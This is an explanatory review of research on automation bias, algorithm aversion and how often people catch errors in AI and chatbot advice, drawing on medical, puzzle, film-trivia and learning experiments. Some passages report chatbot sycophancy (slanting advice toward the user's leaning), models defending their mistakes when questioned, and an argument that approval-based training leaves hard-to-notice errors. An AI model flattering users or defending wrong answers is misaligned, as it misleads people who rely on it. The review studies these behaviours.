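Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort could reflect a failure of detection, because people looked less carefully, or a failure of resistance, because they saw the error but didn't bother to fix it.

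In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 percent of the time, an expert who had been right at first gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

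Some of these reversals might have happened without any AI, because people don't give identical estimates two weeks apart and the study had no second unaided round for comparison. In their final answers, the experts also gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen, but note that giving good independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. The results under time pressure are more worrying. Half of the images in each round had a time limit, which didn't make reversals more frequent but led the experts to rely more on the AI, making the errors from reversals larger.

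*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, found that physicians did worse when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

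Physicians who saw only unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The advice came from GPT-4o, now an old model, but the researchers planted the errors, so the result doesn't depend on how often that model made mistakes.

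The trial probably overstates automation bias, though, because it had no group without AI. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have lacked the correct suggestion that the other group received, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. The pathology study avoids this problem by counting only cases in which experts abandoned their own correct answer. But the physicians in the trial were also more likely than most users to become suspicious, because half of their cases contained an error. If the attention account is right, an error appearing once in a hundred cases would be harder to catch.

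### From professionals to ordinary users

The errors of pilots and physicians show that subject knowledge and training are not enough to ensure that people notice a failure. The physicians had more of both than almost anyone who asks a chatbot a medical question, so ordinary users are unlikely to do better at spotting medical errors. The pathology study also suggests this, since its more experienced experts relied less on the AI. Professionals can also lose the skill they need to check an AI's work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

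However, the specific rates do not apply to ordinary users, who have some advantages. A person asking whether two of their own medicines are safe together has more reason to care about the answer than a physician working through an invented case. Many people also ask about things they know well, such as their job or their town, and may catch errors that would fool an outsider. Much of the classic evidence also comes from non-professionals. Skitka and Manzey both tested students, who were new to the task and had little to lose.

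Professionals also make the opposite mistake. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About three quarters of studies find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. The stronger aversion among experts suggests that laypeople may reject good advice less often than physicians do, but may also accept bad advice more often.

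### How chatbots differ from cockpit aids

These experiments may not describe the situation of chatbot users. Skitka's students had to steer while they watched the gauges, whereas someone using a chatbot usually reads one answer at a time, at their own pace. On the attention account, chatbot users should have attention to spare. But Rosbach and colleagues note that other researchers have found automation bias in people with only one task, and that the difficulty of verifying a system's output may be part of the cause. Spare attention helps most when the output is easy to check. In the flight simulator, the gauges were on the same screen as the aid, and the students knew the gauges were reliable. A chatbot user has to work out what would be a reliable source and then find it.

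Chatbots also explain their advice, which gives users steps, names and figures in which they might notice an error. An operator who is only told to press a button has nothing to examine. Okumura argues that fluent explanations instead make advice seem more credible, and that users have few ways to check a system that covers every subject in the same voice. Either could be true, depending on what the reader knows. An accountant may spot the bad step in an explanation of a tax rule, while someone filing a tax return for the first time may be reassured just by having an explanation. In the extreme case, which some researchers call "cognitive surrender", people adopt a chatbot's answer without thinking for themselves.

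People often decide whether to check advice by how sure the adviser sounds, and Okumura's experiments suggest that chatbots remove this cue when it is most useful. Okumura gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google descriptions of business data that showed a correlation between two things but could not show that one caused the other. The models withheld judgement about the cause in at least 92 percent of their responses to academic prompts, but in only 7 to 18 percent, depending on the model, when the prompt asked for practical advice. A manager who asked what to do would therefore usually have received no sign that the evidence was weak. The scenarios all concerned companies adopting AI, and Okumura did not test how readers responded to the answers.

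Chatbots cover so many subjects that experience is also a poorer guide to their reliability. An aid that diagnoses faults in one system does the same job every day, so its record is a fair indication of how it will do tomorrow. A chatbot that has been right about recipes and spreadsheets for months may still be wrong about tenancy law, and the user may trust it there too.

Errors of omission may be the hardest to notice in a chatbot's answers. Skitka's students knew every kind of event the aid was supposed to announce, so they could have watched for each one themselves. A person who asks a chatbot about a new medicine may not know that the medicine reacts badly with grapefruit, so nothing will look wrong if the answer leaves this out.

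## The view that most reliance is reasonable and can be improved

The students in Skitka's study followed their automated aid into many of its errors, but they still gave more correct responses with it than without it. Many economists and decision researchers would start from that improvement. They think it sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right, because an occasional wrong answer may do less harm than the time lost to checking everything. They add that people also reject good advice, and that trust changes as people learn how a system performs. If they are right, users need better information about when a system fails more than they need general encouragement to doubt it.

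### When checking is worth the cost

Checking an answer pays when

(chance of error) × (loss if the error goes unnoticed) × (chance that checking finds it) > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $20, and a check finds 80 percent of errors but takes a few minutes that the user values at $1.

| Reliability of the answer | Expected saving from a check | Does a $1 check pay? |
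|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 × $20 × 0.8 = $1.60 | Yes |
| 95% | 0.05 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.80 | No |
| 99% | 0.01 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.16 | No |

If a check costs $1 and catches 80 percent of errors, and each accepted error costs $20, checking saves money only when the AI is less than 93.75 percent accurate. At 95 percent accuracy, a user who checked 100 answers would spend $100 to avoid about $80 in losses. A user who checked none would accept about five wrong answers, which an experimenter would record as overreliance. At 99 percent accuracy, checking saves money only if an error would cost more than $125, so the same person could sensibly accept a film's running time and look up a drug dose.

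*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for readers of scientific papers in a world where AI makes papers easy to write. Verifying a paper is better than trusting it only if the chance that it is correct is below 1 − c/D, where c is the effort of verifying and D is the harm from relying on a false result. Readers can also ignore the paper, and if verifying takes enough effort, their best choice is always either to ignore it or to trust it.

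A user who finds an error still has to fix it, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes that cost. If redoing the work costs $3, catching the error saves $17 instead of $20, and the break-even reliability falls to about 92.6 percent. In the same model, people can choose how thoroughly to check. A quick look catches the glaring errors, while a deeper check may mean redoing a calculation or asking an expert. At 95 percent reliability, a quick look that costs 10 cents and catches one error in five would save 20 cents on average, so it is worth doing even though the full check isn't.

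### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that many people do not follow an adviser that is clearly better than they are, as they would if they made this calculation well. In the first of its five studies, participants played an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

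The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice as large on a task about airline passengers. Participants who had seen the model perform were nevertheless less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study this difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one.

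Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off) and let them revise their guess. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers whom Logg and her colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

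Part of the explanation is that Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People in Dietvorst's studies who had no experience of the model also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues used one of Dietvorst's tasks, 88 percent of people chose the algorithm's judgement over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

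Even people who valued advice from algorithms gave it too little weight. Participants who were told that an algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards that average, though they would have done best to adopt it fully. National security professionals discounted advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than laypeople's when the advice came from an algorithm.

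Later reviews suggest that the task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's period. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found that people were slightly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations, but that this depended heavily on context and was changing quickly. Both reviews measured preferences, and people may well prefer AI for tasks it does badly.

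There is some evidence that people's aversion to algorithms can be reduced. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

It is less clear that experience will correct trust in chatbots, because users learn only from the errors they notice. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after each forecast. A chatbot user who misses the errors is more like Logg's participants, who had seen no errors and tended to prefer the algorithm. Users probably learn more from experience if mistakes are obvious, as when code won't run.

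### Matching trust to the task

The classic account of well-placed trust is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that drew on research about trust between people as well as in machines. In their account, poorly calibrated trust can be either overtrust, which leads to misuse, or distrust, which leads to disuse. Making users more suspicious therefore helps only those who trusted the system too much.

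People whose trust is well calibrated on average can still make poor decisions if it lacks *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time about recipes and 91 percent of the time about tenancy law, and a user who asks about both equally often trusts it 95 percent on everything. That trust is exactly right on average. But at the costs in the table above, a user who assumes 95 percent reliability will never check, although checking each legal answer would cost $1 and save $1.44 on average.

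*Specificity* is whether users trust the right parts of a system at the right times. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to summarise a pasted document but not to supply citations from memory. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust when the system or the situation changes, for instance after a company replaces the model behind its chatbot.

Lee and See also cite evidence that trusting people are not necessarily careless. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but present this as a possibility to investigate.

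Trust can rest on a system's performance, on how it works or on the purpose its designers had in mind. The distinction matters for manipulation. A shopping assistant that has recommended good shoes for a year has earned trust in its performance, but the user can learn little from that record about whether a shoe company is paying for the recommendations.

### When users don't know the error rate

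The case for reasonable reliance is weakest where it assumes that users know how reliable an answer is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on measuring the time AI saves, points out that users are not given a model's error rate and have to estimate it by auditing the model's work. They must therefore check some answers to learn whether checking is worthwhile. In the paper's theoretical model, people who believe errors are rarer spend less time checking, whether or not they are right.

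Overestimating a chatbot's reliability also costs more than underestimating it, so *Counting the Bandages* advises people who must be wrong about a model to "be wrong in the paranoid direction". Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is 95 percent reliable when it is really 85 percent. At the costs used above, this user skips a $1 check that would save $2.40 on average, and so loses $1.40 per answer. A user who makes the opposite mistake spends $1 to save 80 cents on average, and loses only 20 cents. A needless check wastes at most the price of the check, but the loss from misplaced trust grows with the stakes.

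An AI system's error rate is especially hard to guess because the system performs unevenly on tasks that look alike. It may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard, a pattern researchers call the *jagged frontier*. In one experiment described in *Counting the Bandages*, researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. Consultants who used the model finished faster than those without it but were wrong more often. They may have trusted the model too much, but *Counting the Bandages* notes that people with an accurate view of the model might also check little if not much depended on the answer. Varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate could separate the two explanations.

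In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when they can see that an AI tool performs unevenly. They showed 577 American adults the tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

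People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. This supports the claim that trust adjusts to experience, but the adjustment was small. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, using it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents while this value fell by 20, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

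Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids by a statistically significant amount more than errors on hard ones (the averages were 23 and 25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to reduce bids more, since they make a tool seem unpredictable. They suggest that people may accept odd patterns of failure if the pattern is clear. People readily use calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else. The failures in the experiment were visible and followed a simple order, so it did not test the harder case in which a user doesn't know that two similar questions differ in difficulty.

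*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examines who checks a chatbot's answers when its error rate is unknown. In the study, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them. Participants could open a Google search with one click, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Checking depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question, and whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

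People who trusted chatbots more checked other sources less. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they accepted its answers more readily. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted the chatbot less because they had checked its answers and found errors. Only ten pence was at stake on each question, so it is hard to call the people who never checked unreasonable. Visiting ordinary websites did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were confusing.

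The experiment still counts against the view that false answers are obvious. If something in the wrong answers had looked suspicious, people should have checked them more often than the right ones. A lawyer for an injured user could also use the economists' argument against a developer. If ordinary users rely on a chatbot sensibly but don't know where it is weak, a developer that does know could tell them.

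### Better decisions from a flattering chatbot

For sycophancy, the best evidence that reliance can be reasonable comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing money and estimating a tax bill. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o, with instructions that made it behave either like an ordinary consumer product or more sycophantically.

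The ordinary version was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised were supportive. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82 percent predicted that such a chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

The chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. Among participants who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

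The more sycophantic version raised the supportive share to 77 percent, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Even so, people ended up no further apart than if they had decided alone. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024.

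Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users extract information from the advice and allow for its slant. Someone who knows that a friend always gives restaurants one star too many can read four stars as three. The correction fails if the friend starts adding two stars without warning, which would explain why extra sycophancy still influenced people. Participants who used AI at least weekly also converged more, as they would if they had learned how much to discount. But the researchers describe their evidence about these mechanisms as exploratory, and much of it is correlational. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been but not how one-sided, so the experiment shows some resistance without establishing that anyone noticed the flattery.

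Conlon and Schwardmann caution that their results do not rule out harm in some settings. They expect sycophancy may do more to confirm people's existing views where identity is involved, and point to earlier experiments on politics and personal conflict. Their participants also made short, mostly low-stakes decisions, which are a poor guide to months of conversation about a marriage or a business.

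The comparison was also with having no adviser, so the chatbot could have improved decisions and still have done less good than an impartial one. The weaker results from the more sycophantic version suggest that it did less good. A user who makes a better decision has little reason to suspect that the advice was slanted.

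## Whether users catch false answers

Researchers have tested whether users notice false answers by planting errors, a more direct test than Conlon and Schwardmann's study, which did not ask whether people had noticed the chatbot's slant. If users know enough about hallucination, they should reject or check most of the wrong answers they see. In most of these experiments, participants accepted them instead, though the strength of this evidence depends on the kind of error and on what participants had reason to expect.

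### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

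Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no chatbot. The rest consulted one on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Average with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | about 51 |
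| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 49.6 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 63.3 |

(The columns for the chatbot include puzzles on which participants chose not to use it.)

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones that many people would have given anyway. Comparing participants with people who had no AI avoids this problem, and shows that their success rate was about 14 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong. They consulted it on only about half of those puzzles, so the loss when they did was probably nearer 27 points.

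Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, and people who had seen more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People who noticed an error and followed it anyway would presumably have felt less sure, so most of these mistakes look like failures to notice the error. Confidence was still related to accuracy, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22 percent better odds of a correct answer.

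In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced the share of puzzles people solved without AI from 47 to 33 percent. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71 percent of puzzles when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. Some of the lower scores under the time limit reflect people running out of time. But the limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, as 72 percent did so with the limit and 75 percent without it.

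Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback helped more. In Study 3, which had 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42 percent of it, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also rejected less of the right advice, 8 percent instead of 12. If each rejection is counted as flagging the advice as wrong, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which made the difference.

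Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more were worse at resisting its errors. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were better at resisting them.

### Questions that people could have declined to answer

People who can't judge an answer can still admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people would admit this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI answers came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

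When they were not paid for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2 percent. In one of the experiments, the researchers also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in a search engine. Unpaid participants without AI declined to answer 35 percent of the questions, got 27 percent right and got 38 percent wrong. Those who saw the AI's answer declined 1 percent, got 7 percent right and got 92 percent wrong. Much of the increase in wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, but the fall in correct answers means that people also got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

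Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it slightly less often than unpaid participants did (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment). They got about 16 percent of the questions right, against about 10 percent for unpaid participants with AI. They declined to answer at most 8 percent of the time, far less than people without AI did. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked the answers elsewhere, and hardly anyone knows for certain what uniform a film team wore. The experiments are therefore best read as a test of what people do with an answer they can hardly judge.

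### Learners and professionals asked to look for errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could check the chatbot's replies using an online textbook and web search. Each reply had a button below it for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reporting errors.

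*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) found that learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their practice scores suggest that this was not the usual reason errors went unreported.

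Learners reported fewer of the chatbot's errors if they trusted it more, had less experience with chatbots, or were not native English speakers. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people who knew less about statistics. Some participants said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This doesn't work for beginners, who have few existing beliefs about the subject.

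Misleading AI explanations also made novice medical students' diagnoses significantly less accurate in a randomised trial of 111 students (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

Experts do better than ordinary users but still miss many errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught omissions about as often as false statements, perhaps because physicians, unlike patients, know what such a message should contain.

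In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments. They caught 51 percent of false positives, in which the system reports something that isn't there, and 40 percent of false negatives, in which it misses something that is. But they often did not act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own ratings after 21 percent of the planted errors, slightly more than the 17 percent after correct assessments.

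| Who was checking | What counted as catching an error | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solvers, Study 1 (Shaw and Nave) | Rejecting the advice | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Puzzle solvers with reward and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Rejecting the advice | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Statistics learners (Li and colleagues) | Reporting the reply | about 15% | not given | – |
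| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Catching the error in review | 25–33% | not given | – |
| Teaching experts (*EduPanel*) | Disagreeing with the assessment | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |

These tasks differ too much to compare exactly, but every group missed more than half of the errors. In the studies that also counted false alarms, people rejected few correct answers. What they knew about AI in general had not made them quick to doubt its answers.

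### Which errors people notice

People are most likely to notice an error that contradicts something they know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first discussions were about questions on which students' confidence averaged more than 90 percent. In the first of these, when the AI disagreed with a student, it changed the student's mind 84 percent of the time if it was right and still did so 57 percent of the time if it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right.

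When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' study was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less accurate, while those who were more confident or knew more about chatbots were more accurate.

Explanations can make an error harder to see. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose, for each student, a question the student had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average, and had the AI defend a wrong answer. The AI persuaded 17 percent of the students when it only stated that the wrong answer was correct, and 42 percent when it discussed the question with them. This is evidence against the idea that explanations protect people by giving them more to check, at least when the AI has been told to persuade them. Ordinary chatbots aren't told to defend wrong answers, but they often defend their mistakes when users question them.

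Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies. Readers of a long answer may lose track of the step that went wrong.

Users need no outside knowledge to catch an answer that contradicts itself, but they do have to read all of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes 18 current models made on simple questions. It found 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure, nearly all of them involving the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, so a user who read only the final answer would not have seen the contradiction.

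Absurd claims, such as Google's microscopic bees, are the errors most likely to be obvious, because they contradict what almost everyone knows. But many wrong answers are close to the truth. In 40 percent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In another 8 percent, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a question in which some detail was different. A person who half remembers a riddle can easily make the same mistake and take the model's answer as confirmation. Shaw and Nave's puzzles probably worked in a similar way, since the chatbot made the error people were already inclined to make.

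An invented citation, like the case number ChatGPT gave Riehl, is probably among the hardest errors to notice, because the user has to look it up. The learners in Li's study seldom caught errors even with a textbook and a search engine open. These experiments do not measure how often people catch false citations in particular, so the comparison with other errors is based more on reasoning than on data.

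### Whether following the AI was a fair bet

An economist could object that these experiments are unfair. People have learned from ordinary use that chatbots are usually right, so following one is sensible, but the experimenter secretly supplies one that is wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave's results support this objection. In Study 1, people solved about 51 percent of the puzzles with the chatbot and 46 percent without it, so they did better on average even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

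Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation by using a model that was almost always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing how bad the model was, so following it could still have been reasonable. The effect of payment is better evidence against this explanation. People who stood to lose 10 cents followed the same bad advice less and scored higher, which means the unpaid participants could have been more careful.

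Experiments with feedback largely escape the objection, because participants can learn that the adviser is unreliable. People who received rewards and feedback from Shaw and Nave solved 64 percent of the puzzles without AI, so they were better guides than a chatbot that was right half the time. They nevertheless followed most of its wrong answers, and having the chatbot did not improve their overall score. (The figures include early puzzles, before they could have learned much.)

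Jones and colleagues ran a harder test. In their first experiment, which had 123 participants, some students saw the AI argue for the wrong answer four times in a row and learned each time that it was wrong. On a fifth question, which they were unsure about, 61 percent still adopted the AI's answer, compared with about 40 percent who would have switched by chance. Because there were only two possible answers, the AI's record of being wrong should have led them to choose the other one. When the researchers repeated the test with a question that students felt sure about, only 21 percent adopted the AI's answer.

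Students who received no feedback could not tell a good adviser from a bad one. After four discussions, an AI that had been wrong every time persuaded 89 percent of them on a question they were unsure about, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90 percent. They rated the first AI as wrong somewhat more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0), so they may have had a faint suspicion that they didn't act on. They had been told in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. However, the questions were unusually deceptive. Students got only 49 percent right at first, about what they would have scored by guessing, so they had good reason to want advice.

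Learners in the study by Li and colleagues received a bonus for reporting errors, and they could use an answer and still report it. A reasonable assumption that the chatbot was reliable overall therefore does not explain why they reported so few errors. At most, it explains why they did not spend more time checking.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 people in the United Kingdom try medical self-diagnosis, without planting any errors in the chatbots' answers. They found that the chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers, and that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement. The result does not show how much of the problem came from users missing the chatbots' mistakes, because a chatbot can also fail if a user describes the symptoms badly.

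Even where the objection succeeds, it can mainly show that users were not foolish to accept a wrong answer. It does not show that the answer was obviously wrong. If users could tell which answers were false, they would reject those and accept the rest, however often the chatbot erred, and would not need to rely on its average reliability. A developer who argues that users were relying on that average therefore gives up much of the claim that the danger was open and obvious.

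### How often current models err

The experiments mostly used models that are now old or that were told to make mistakes. To test current models, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five of the 18 models failed on 2 to 4 percent of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 6.6 percent. The two weakest models, both small and fast, failed on 25 and 31 percent.

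These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the models had no search engine or other tools. That selection makes models look worse than they are on a typical simple question, but people often ask about things far more obscure than a picture of mugs. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three stronger models from 2026, which were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question.

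People could catch many of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues recorded if they checked the answers. Human testers answered 91 percent of a sample of the questions correctly, typically in about a minute for those that involved images. But people may use a chatbot to save that time. Asking the same model again would not always help, because about half of the models' lost reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A second model can also fail on the same question. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes.

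The answers also do not reliably contain signs of doubt. Hedges or alternative answers appeared in 39 percent of failures by Anthropic's models, 14 percent by Google's and 7 percent by OpenAI's. The researchers did not measure how often correct answers contain similar hedges, so it is unclear whether a hedge should make a user suspicious.

It is also unclear whether errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. The experiments that report an error rate used high ones, from about a quarter in *EduPanel* to nearly 100% in the film study. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI system that reviewed financial summaries checked fewer figures when it learned that errors were rarer, but people may behave differently. Manzey's students were no worse at catching an error after twenty correct diagnoses than after five.

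The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, even if users pay just as much attention. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training models on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. This is a prediction about AI-generated research, not a measurement. It should apply less to subjects such as arithmetic, where developers can check answers automatically instead of relying on human approval.

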